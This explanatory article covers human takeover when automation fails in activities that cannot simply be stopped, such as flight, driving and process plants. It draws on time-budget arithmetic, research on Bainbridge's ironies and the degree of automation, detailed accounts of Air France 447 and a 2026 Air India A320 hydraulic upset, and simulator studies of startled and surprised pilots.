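# Human decision-making when automation fails and the activity cannot be stopped

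## What it means for a failure to forbid stopping

Delegated automation is a system that carries out a task a person would otherwise do, while a person remains responsible or on call. Examples include autopilots, automated cars, ship control systems, some medical machines and software agents. The operator is the person who has to act when the automation fails, such as a pilot, driver, remote assistant, engineer or perfusionist (the specialist who runs a heart-lung machine during surgery).

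When automation fails in a car on a quiet road, the driver can usually brake, pull over and work out what went wrong. The pilots of an airliner at cruising height cannot stop, because wings produce lift only while the aircraft moves through the air. Someone or something must keep flying it until it lands. Both vehicles need to reach a safe state, a condition in which the activity can remain without unacceptable risk. The car may get there in seconds, but the airliner may take an hour. During that hour, safety depends on the fallback, which is the person, simpler machine or procedure that takes over when the automation fails.

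Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state, usually by stopping. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 published requirements for robots that work alongside people. Its example of a good response to failure is a robot that enters a safe mode, alerts the human, or both. Where no safe mode exists, the design has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps the essential function going after a failure. Often it does so in a degraded mode, with some functions lost and procedures changed. One way to build such a system is runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor and backup take control before a complex system leaves its safe limits.

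In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped condition that a vehicle should reach when a trip cannot continue. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society on SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, ranks places that might qualify, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Whether the traffic lane qualifies is disputed.

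### Why stopping may be unavailable

The most obvious reason an operator can't simply stop after a failure is momentum. A vehicle that has lost its automation, or even its engine, keeps moving, and anything within its stopping distance is in danger no matter how quickly the operator decides to stop.

In other activities, the machine's function has to continue. An aircraft has to keep flying and a patient's blood has to keep circulating, so stopping the machine causes the accident. Because a better way of stopping would not help, the operator needs a second way of doing the same job.

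Sometimes the machine can stop, but the place where it would stop is dangerous. A car stopped in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in a burning tunnel is still unsafe, and it may endanger other people too. It must still be able to move far enough to reach somewhere safer.

The last reason an activity cannot be stopped is that a change is half finished. If a program halts after taking money from one account but before paying it into another, the records will be wrong. Even though nothing is physically moving, stopping halfway is worse than finishing the change or never starting it, so the operator must be able to complete or reverse it.

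These reasons can overlap. An airliner late in its take-off run is moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway, and a few seconds later it depends on continued flight. It is still useful to separate the reasons, because each calls for a different fallback, and a fallback built for one may be useless for another.

### How the automation fails

Automation can hand control back abruptly, as when an autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds, and the operator must take over without preparation. The operator at least knows that something has happened, though perhaps not why or what state the machine is in.

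Automation can also keep acting wrongly, for example by steering, pumping or deleting files based on false data or a mistaken rule. The operator then has to notice the problem and override or disconnect the system before repairing the damage. Often the failure is silent, meaning that the automation gives no warning of it. This can happen even when no equipment is broken. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) examines autoflight systems that work as designed but still cause safety events, and attributes these events to interfaces that did not show the crew what the automation was doing.

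The automation may also stop itself in a dangerous place. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary gives the example of a car that loses critical sensors when it strikes a deer. The car can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in the lane. This is designed as a fail-safe response, but whether it is safe depends on the traffic behind.

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify automation failures. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue that definitions in the experimental literature are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad to explain how people perform. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers a complementary scheme based on the distinction between skill, rules and knowledge. The division into abrupt handback, continued wrong action and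 dangerous halt is cruder than either, but it follows what the operator has to do next: take over the task, take control away from the machine, or get the machine moving again.

### The timing condition

The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of a failure and the point after which harm can no longer be avoided. A person can serve as the fallback only if

notice + understand + choose + act + machine response ≤ time budget

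where each term on the left is a duration. The first four make up the takeover, the transfer of control from the automation to a person, including the person's first effective action. Machine response is the delay before the brakes, rudder or pump does what the person has asked of it.

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its automation fails, 120 metres from an obstacle. The driver can brake at 8 m/s². Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so 900 / 16, or about 56 metres. That leaves 64 metres before braking must begin, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds, and this is the time budget.

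| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 60 m | 116 m | Stops 4 m short |
| 2.7 s | 81 m | 137 m | Hits the obstacle |

The slower driver reacts 0.7 seconds later than the quicker one and reaches the obstacle still doing about 60 km/h. The example assumes that the brakes work instantly. If they take 0.2 seconds to engage, the quicker driver also hits the obstacle, at roughly 20 km/h. Speed matters more than either delay. At 15 m/s the braking distance falls to 14 metres and the time budget rises to about 7 seconds, so a car that slows down before handing over control gives its driver far more time and distance than faster reactions could.

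Several things can increase the left side of the inequality. Startle, a fast, involuntary bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, can disrupt the first seconds. Surprise is a reaction to an event that does not fit what a person expected or understood, and it can occur without a loud noise or jolt. A surprised operator may need to reframe, replacing a mistaken understanding of the situation with one that fits the evidence, before they can sensibly choose an action. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on people and automation, reports that people resume control more slowly when they are doing several things at once or perceive no time pressure. The latter is a problem when time is short but the display does not show it.

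A silent failure can shorten the time people have to respond. That time starts at the first usable sign of the failure, and by then the failure may have used up much of the margin.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The condition treats the operator's speed as a given, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself reduces that speed. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". Those tasks tend to be rare and hard, and the operator no longer does the easy, frequent work that used to keep them in practice.

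Bainbridge described how automation erodes several of an operator's abilities, including manual control. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. If the readings swing after this operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. A process that needs manual takeover probably has something wrong with it, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

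Someone who must take over an automated plant at once also has to decide with minimal information about its current state. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Monitoring the plant can't make up for it, because laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that the most successful ones, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

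The paper also takes up the case in which nobody can stop, and its answer turns on the time budget:

- Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut down automatically.
- Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.
- Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.
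- In between, an operator can "buy time" with overlearned responses, which are actions drilled so often that they need little thought. These demand frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the system to cover every category of failure.

An aircraft in the air was Bainbridge's example of a process that someone or something must stabilise because it cannot be shut down.

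*Ironies of Automation* contains little data of its own, but its argument has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites newer evidence from an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better in practice but scored lower in the exam, which they took without it. Bainbridge's case concerns veterans who have lost a skill rather than students who never learned one, but the result is much the same for someone who has to take over.

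In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little direction. These supervisors approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and software developers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to check. Theirs is a position paper, and they call the evidence emerging. Some of it comes from users' own accounts, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

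### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Bainbridge compared automation with its absence, and later researchers asked whether the amount of automation matters. Their term for this amount is the degree of automation, which rises as a system does more of the work at each of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and as it moves into the later stages. Their best-known finding is that a higher degree improves routine performance but worsens performance after the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

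The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing) and performance after failure declined. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance once people had to do the task by hand, though the second figure rests on only nine experiments. The loss was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. NASA training slides repeat the finding and add that transparency can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness.

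Most of the participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Those four experiments give the effect little support. Airline pilots showed the routine benefit, but the degree of automation had no measurable relation to performance, workload or awareness among en-route air traffic controllers.

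The two critics then had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, with varying amounts of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that situation awareness rose with more automation and that the predicted effects on workload and on performance after failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because what failed was a plant valve, which did not close, while the computerised procedure system helping the crew kept working. They also noted that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. Crews were tested on which readings were important, not on their current values, and their ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020) the critics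 answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve is strong, since a working aid ought to help a crew with a fault elsewhere in the plant. The nuclear study therefore does not count as a refutation, but evidence that trained professionals suffer the loss is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues themselves treat the question as open for real work settings.

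A newer experiment, also with students, supports part of the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the decision to the participant. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed six. These failures were silent, because the indicator still showed the automation as active.

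Participants with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they resolved about as many of them, which suggests that the task usually left enough time for a slow response. In a task that allows only a few seconds, the same delay would mean not resolving the problem at all. For each point that a participant's self-rated workload beforehand rose above their own average, on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. An earlier experiment by the same group had found no effect of workload, so this result needs to be replicated before it is used in design.

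## Autopilot disconnection in cruise: Air France 447 and an Air India A320

Experiments have not settled how effectively trained professionals recover when automation fails. An accident investigation covers only one crew on one flight, so it can't settle the question either, but it can show almost second by second what that crew saw and did. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The fault that caused the disconnection cleared in about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

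### From the disconnection to the sea

The fullest account of the Air France 447 accident is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, based it on the two flight recorders that search teams raised from the seabed in 2011.

Eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the captain had left the cockpit to rest, as captains commonly do on long flights. The co-pilot flying from the right-hand seat was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other co-pilot, monitoring from the left, had more than twice as many. The flying pilot was uneasy about the storm belt ahead and had said several times that he wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. Two minutes before the disconnection, the crew turned slightly left and chose a lower speed, so the autothrust, which controls engine power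 automatically, was reducing it.

The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. Ice crystals collected inside the probes faster than the heaters could melt them, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. When the flight computers detected that the speeds no longer agreed, they disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and changed the control law, the rule that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

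A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In the A330's normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling point even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The alternate law that replaced it had no such protection, so the pilots had to avoid a stall themselves, with the help of a synthetic voice that repeats the word "stall".

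| Time (UTC) | Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls right. The flying pilot takes the controls and moves the stick left and back. |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, then again briefly at 2:10:13. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
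| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose. |
| 2:11:37 | 92 | The monitoring pilot takes control. The flying pilot takes it back almost at once. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
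| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The monitoring pilot noticed the climb early. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he said "Go back down" twice, 22 seconds after the disconnection. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

At that height the engines have little power to spare, so an airliner can climb fast only by giving up speed. Flight 447 climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. Its engines were also turning at 84% of their rated speed, when level flight needed 95%. The autothrust had been slowing the aircraft, and its disconnection locked the power at that setting. The flying pilot raised the power 18 seconds after the disconnection, but by then the aircraft was climbing steeply. It reached about 38,000 feet with its nose 16 degrees up and then began to fall. As the pilot kept pulling back, the horizontal stabiliser at the tail moved automatically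 to a nose-up position and stayed there.

At impact the aircraft's nose was still 16 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, and moving over the sea at 107 knots, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. But an instrument showing only the nose position would have suggested a climb.

### Why the cues misled

In cruise at Mach 0.8, or 80% of the speed of sound, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers the stall warning. In steady flight, each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, compared with 5 knots during take-off or approach, so 1.5 degrees corresponds to roughly 40 knots. A pilot watching the speed would see a comfortable margin, but a gust or a pull on the stick can raise the angle of attack by that much before the speed changes. Flight 447's co-pilots had practised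 approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

The first stall warnings were also shorter than they should have been. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, which the computers calculate using the probes that had iced up. A falsely low Mach number raised the trigger point to about 10 degrees and cut the warning off. The BEA calculated that it should have continued until about ten seconds after the disconnection and sounded again soon afterwards. The crew heard two fragments, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

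The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the cockpit's warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. Other cues also suggested high speed. The aircraft began to shake, as it does near a stall, but the co-pilots' training had also linked shaking to excessive speed. When the right-hand probe thawed, its reading jumped, so the arrow that predicts speed showed the aircraft accelerating. Nearly a minute into the continuous stall warning, the flying pilot said he had the impression that they "have speed", and he pulled the engines back to idle.

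The flight director provided more direct guidance. Its two green bars, in the middle of each pilot's main display, show how to move the stick to follow the path the computers have calculated. The bars disappear when too few speed readings agree and return by themselves once two readings match, but the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot switches them on again. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires the crew to turn the flight director off, but this crew left it on.

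The flight director bars disappeared three seconds after the autopilot disconnected and came back several times. When they returned at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 they stayed visible for almost a minute, with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The continuous stall warning began four seconds into that period, while the bars still indicated slightly more nose-up. Only a small line of text showed that the target had changed from holding the cruising level to climbing.

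The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the flight director bars, perhaps believing that they would keep him at the cruising level. This is an inference, because he never mentioned the bars and the recorders stored when they were visible but not where they were. The investigators had to recalculate the bars' positions.

Once the aircraft was deep in the stall, the stall warning could stop when the pilot raised the nose and return when he lowered it, the opposite of what it should do. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading, so the computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms on an aircraft that is barely moving. But flight 447 was falling with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and at that angle the speed probes gave readings below 60 knots, so the warning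 stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle-of-attack readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he then raised the nose, and the warning stopped.

A pilot who trusted the stall warning in those minutes would have concluded the opposite of what was true. The pattern of warnings can't explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the BEA considered that by then it was doubtless too late to recover. Its main effect was to make it harder for the captain to understand what was happening.

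When the captain returned, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he had left, so he could not tell from the altimeter that it had climbed and fallen in between. No instrument displayed the angle of attack. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but they could not say what had happened. He needed an account of the previous 97 seconds, and nobody had time to give him one. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he too never identified the stall.

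### Startle and the held nose-up input

The investigators treated the flying pilot's first pull on the stick and his later inputs as separate problems. They attributed the violence of the first reaction to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. He also had some reason to pull, because the nose had just dropped by about two degrees in turbulence and the altimeter reading had fallen by about 300 feet. The aircraft corrects its altitude calculation for speed, so the false speed reading caused this fall. If he saw it, he might well have wanted to regain his cruising level.

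The BEA found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept raising the nose. Investigators examined his seat and ruled out, with reasonable certainty, an awkward position as the cause. They listed other possibilities without choosing between them. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level or reading messages, he may have been carrying out the climb he had wanted earlier, or he may have had no attention left for the flight path. Turbulence could also have masked the effect of his inputs. The recordings don't show which explanation is right, because he never said what he was trying to do.

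An earlier flight suggests that pulling back in surprise need not be fatal. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, much as on flight 447. One pulled the stick as far as it would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. But unlike the crew of flight 447, they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded. For four minutes the ride was violent, with forces ranging from almost twice normal gravity to slightly less than weightlessness, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

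On flight 447 the monitoring pilot was badly placed to correct his colleague. On the A330 one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the side-stick, and at night in cloud there was no visible horizon to show that the nose was rising. Early in the climb he spent about seven seconds reading out warning messages. Later he switched the right-hand display to a different source of speed data, apparently to help, but the original probe was about to recover, so the flying pilot saw a false speed for longer. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. It drowned out much else, and neither pilot cancelled it.

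### How other crews fared

The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s and A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. It chose cases with enough recorded data, so they show what crews usually did but not how often such events end well. The autopilot disconnected every time. The longest continuous loss of valid speed was 3 minutes and 20 seconds, several times longer than the first loss on flight 447's left-hand display. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

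None of these crews appears to have carried out the procedure written for the failure. Its first steps, which pilots are supposed to know by heart, are to turn off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust, then set a known nose angle and engine power. Four crews never correctly identified the problem. In five cases the engines stayed locked at their old power for more than a minute. Seven crews re-engaged an autopilot during the event, two of them while it was using two speed readings that agreed but were both wrong.

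The crews did look after the flight path, either keeping roughly the nose angle they had been flying with or descending to gain margin. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, once because of a distinct movement of the controls and otherwise because of turbulence. Five crews descended after it, but in a wider set of 17 reports many pilots regarded the warning as inconsistent with their situation. Disregarding it did little harm as long as the nose angle stayed the same. The BEA therefore thought that other crews might well have ignored the first, brief warning on flight 447, as these two pilots did.

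The investigators also simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection with no stick inputs. The aircraft would gradually have rolled, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. If the crew had only kept the wings level, the aircraft would therefore have been near its original altitude when the left-hand speed reading returned after half a minute.

The crew could not have done nothing indefinitely, because the locked engines gave too little thrust for level flight. In alternate law the A330 also does not naturally lower its nose as it slows, and the BEA noted that with too little thrust it would eventually stall even if nobody touched the stick. The crew therefore had to barely adjust the pitch and restore thrust, which is close to what the procedure prescribes. Bainbridge thought this kind of drilled response could "buy time", but the co-pilots had never practised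 it at high altitude. In their simulator session on unreliable speed, the failure had produced none of the warning messages they saw over the Atlantic.

Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes iced up and that a procedure existed. Because earlier flights with iced probes had not strayed far from their paths, they considered the risk under control, and nobody acted on the fact that crews were not using the procedure. Air France had begun to replace the probes with a different model and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

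### The dispute over responsibility

Accident investigators do not assign blame, and the criminal case was separate. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but it still came to trial, and in 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), prosecutors had to prove negligence and show how it caused the crash, and they had failed to establish the causal link.

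After an eight-week appeal trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problems and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for iced probes or informed them adequately. During the trial, a lawyer for Air France said the airline had the means to provide high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary".

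Airbus (2026) said on the day of the verdict that the decision contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier submissions. Prosecutors did ask the court to drop the charges at the first trial, but they sought a conviction on appeal. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal on points of law to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. According to Insurance Journal, a lawyer for the families told Reuters that the evidence could be heard a third time if that court found fault with the verdict.

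The BEA's civil investigation listed the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. It explained those events partly by the lack of high-altitude training, the absence of a clear display of the speed disagreement, and the failure to learn from earlier flights. The court's ruling did differ from the investigation's findings, but press accounts that say the investigation mainly faulted the pilots can overstate the difference.

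The 13 earlier cases can support the companies, because other airline crews had the same failure and kept control, but they can also support the families, because they showed before anyone died that crews were not using the official fallback. "Solely and entirely" still goes well beyond the technical findings, which say that the nose-up inputs contributed directly to the crash. A court can hold a company responsible for a mistake it left its pilots likely to make, but the two French courts disagreed on whether the evidence proves that link between the company's conduct and the pilots' mistake.

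### Air India, August 2026

Flight 447 still responded to every input from its crew. An Air India crew lost that response as well on 4 August 2026, when the controls of flight AI2379 stopped working at 36,000 feet. The aircraft, an Airbus A320neo with 145 people on board, was cruising from Phuket to Delhi. Three separate hydraulic systems power an A320's main control surfaces, so that the loss of one does not matter much.

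India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published the sequence a month later in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). The flight control system detected the loss of the first hydraulic system at 04:02:43 UTC and the loss of the other two at 04:02:47. The autopilot disconnected at 04:02:48 and a continuous alarm began. Three seconds later, a stall warning sounded for two seconds. The first hydraulic system recovered at about 04:02:52, nine seconds after its loss, and the others followed within seconds. The aircraft had risen 372 feet above its assigned level and then dropped to 292 feet below it.

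The co-pilot was flying when the stall warning sounded. He pushed his side-stick forward, the standard response, but the nose did not go down, according to *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* (Raj, 2026). The article draws on Airbus's initial analysis of the flight data, which showed that the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that control pitch and roll, were unavailable for about four seconds and moved without any command from the pilots. The captain, who had been monitoring, then took over the controls. The AAIB did not say exactly when this happened or describe the captain's inputs, so it is unclear whether the change of pilot made any difference.

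The co-pilot completed the human steps in the timing condition (noticing, choosing and acting) within a few seconds, but the aircraft did not respond. Training could not have made it respond. The aircraft became controllable again because the hydraulics came back. The AAIB has not said how much of the drop came from the failure and how much from forward stick taking effect when pressure returned.

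The seat-belt signs were off, and the rapid pitching threw passengers and cabin crew against the overhead bins, injuring 24 people, four of them seriously. The crew continued to Delhi and landed almost an hour and a half after the upset. The quickest way to reach safety was to fly to a runway, although Hindustan Times' *Hydraulics fail in seconds, no route diversion* (2026) listed the decision not to divert to a nearer one among the questions investigators had left open.

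The cause was still undetermined when the preliminary report came out on 4 September. Accounts also differ on the timings. The New Indian Express's *AI's Phuket-Delhi flight lost controls for four seconds after multiple hydraulic failures* (2026) reported that Airbus's analysis put the three losses within two seconds and the recovery at seven seconds. Airbus asked Air India to check pressure sensors, switches and wiring as well as the hydraulics, which suggests that a false indication of lost pressure was still possible.

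The aircraft departed with one known defect. The unit that lets the green and yellow systems power each other had been out of service since 28 July, and the rules allowed the aircraft to fly without it. The unit does not serve the blue system, so its absence alone cannot explain the loss of all three hydraulic systems.

The Straits Times' *Air India A320 issued stall warning when seatbelt signs off, injuring 24* (2026) reported that the captain later tested positive for a psychoactive substance and that Air India dismissed him. The AAIB called the result a serious concern, but its findings do not connect the drug use to the hydraulic failure or the upset, according to The New Indian Express' *AI Phuket-Delhi flight lost all three hydraulics at 36,000 ft* (2026).

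## Simulator experiments on startled and surprised pilots

French investigators partly attributed how violently the pilot flying Air France 447 first reacted to startle. They can't test that explanation with flight recorder data, which doesn't show what the same pilot would have done if he had expected the failure. Researchers can make such comparisons in a simulator by giving pilots the same emergency with and without warning, or with and without a loud bang.

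Much of this research comes from Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute. It builds on a model of startle and surprise that *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) describes in full.

### The Landman model

In the model, flying is a loop of perception, appraisal and action. The pilot notices something, works out what it means and whether it is a threat, and then acts. The action changes what the pilot notices next. Appraisal can be fast and almost automatic, or slow and effortful.

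A frame guides all three steps. It is a mental structure, such as a story, map or plan, that links observations and gives them meaning. A pilot's frame for a normal descent includes where to look, what should happen next and which actions are appropriate. Expert chess players use frames to reproduce a position quickly and accurately, which they can do only if the position makes sense in terms of the game. People build frames from experience and keep those they aren't using in long-term memory.

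When something unexpected happens, the model runs as follows:

1. A fast appraisal of a stimulus as a threat triggers startle. Stress rises, and the pilot examines the stimulus more closely. If it makes sense, like lightning in a forecast storm, the loop carries on.
2. Surprise follows only if an observation conflicts with the active frame strongly enough to cross a threshold, so pilots can miss faint signs of something they think unlikely.
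3. The surprised pilot tries to make sense of the conflict. They may decide that they misread an instrument and keep the frame, add detail to it, or replace it with another. People tend to avoid replacing it.
4. Once a fitting frame is in place, the right action becomes obvious. Without one, the pilot reacts to one thing at a time and may fix on a single problem.

Stress does the most harm while the pilot is trying to reframe. Reframing needs working memory and the ability to move attention between tasks, and stress reduces both. It also draws attention towards alarms and other threatening stimuli, and away from the pilot's goals. People under stress prefer simple, familiar solutions, so a pilot may adopt the frame that comes to mind most easily even if it doesn't fit. This stress can come from startle, from surprise, or from a threat that grows slowly without startling anyone.

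In one of Landman's examples, a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane in 2013 began to climb unexpectedly because the crew had selected the wrong autopilot mode. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. Later in the descent, the aircraft banked to the left because the rudder was still slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off. That explanation had been right the first time, so it was probably the easiest to recall.

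Landman chose this case and three others because they seemed to demonstrate parts of the model, so they illustrate the model but don't test it. In a better test, researchers misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banking. When the participants then had to level the wings, the false expectation made them move the controls the wrong way 7.8 times as often in a simulator and 2.6 times as often in a real aircraft. The wrong movements came too quickly for overwhelming startle or surprise to have caused them. Experienced pilots make this kind of error less often, and nobody had yet tested whether false expectations affect them as strongly.

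### The same emergency with and without warning

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested airline pilots on emergencies presented in the familiar way used in training and then unexpectedly. According to Landman's review, the pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected events, some of them exceptionally long. They also had trouble recognising an unexpected wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and responding to it correctly.

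In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (Martin, Murray and colleagues, 2016), pilots broke off the same landing approach twice, once normally and once with a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The noise didn't require any change of plan, but a third of the pilots started the climb away from the runway late.

In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (2014), Schroeder and colleagues led pilots to expect a different event and then used a sudden tailwind to stall the aircraft on final approach. Although the pilots had carried out the recovery procedure many times, 78% made errors in it. But the study had no comparison flight in which pilots expected the stall, so they might have made some of the errors even if they had expected it. Casner and colleagues compared expected and unexpected events, but they did not report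 checking whether the unexpected ones had surprised the pilots.

Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), included both the comparison and the check. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, attended a 20-minute briefing and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of which were stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, in which a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim moved towards nose-up.

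The researchers told each pilot that one of the stalls would come at a landmark. Before the other, they said the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, and just as the stall began they asked the pilot to read a sickness scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the expected stall first. The researchers scored four actions based on the official recovery procedure.

| Recovery action | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
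|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making strong corrections to roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond promptly to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the criteria when the stall was unexpected than when it was expected. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of this delay must have come from the pilots looking away from the displays. Surprise made the recovery less orderly, but all the pilots recovered without approaching critical safety limits. They lost an average of 1,693 feet, compared with 1,508 feet when they expected the stall.

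On scales from 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and of startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which was not statistically significant, and heart rate went up by about 14 beats per minute both times. These results fit the idea that a wrong frame can spoil a response without much extra stress. But the pilots knew both times that researchers were watching them, which may have hidden a difference in stress.

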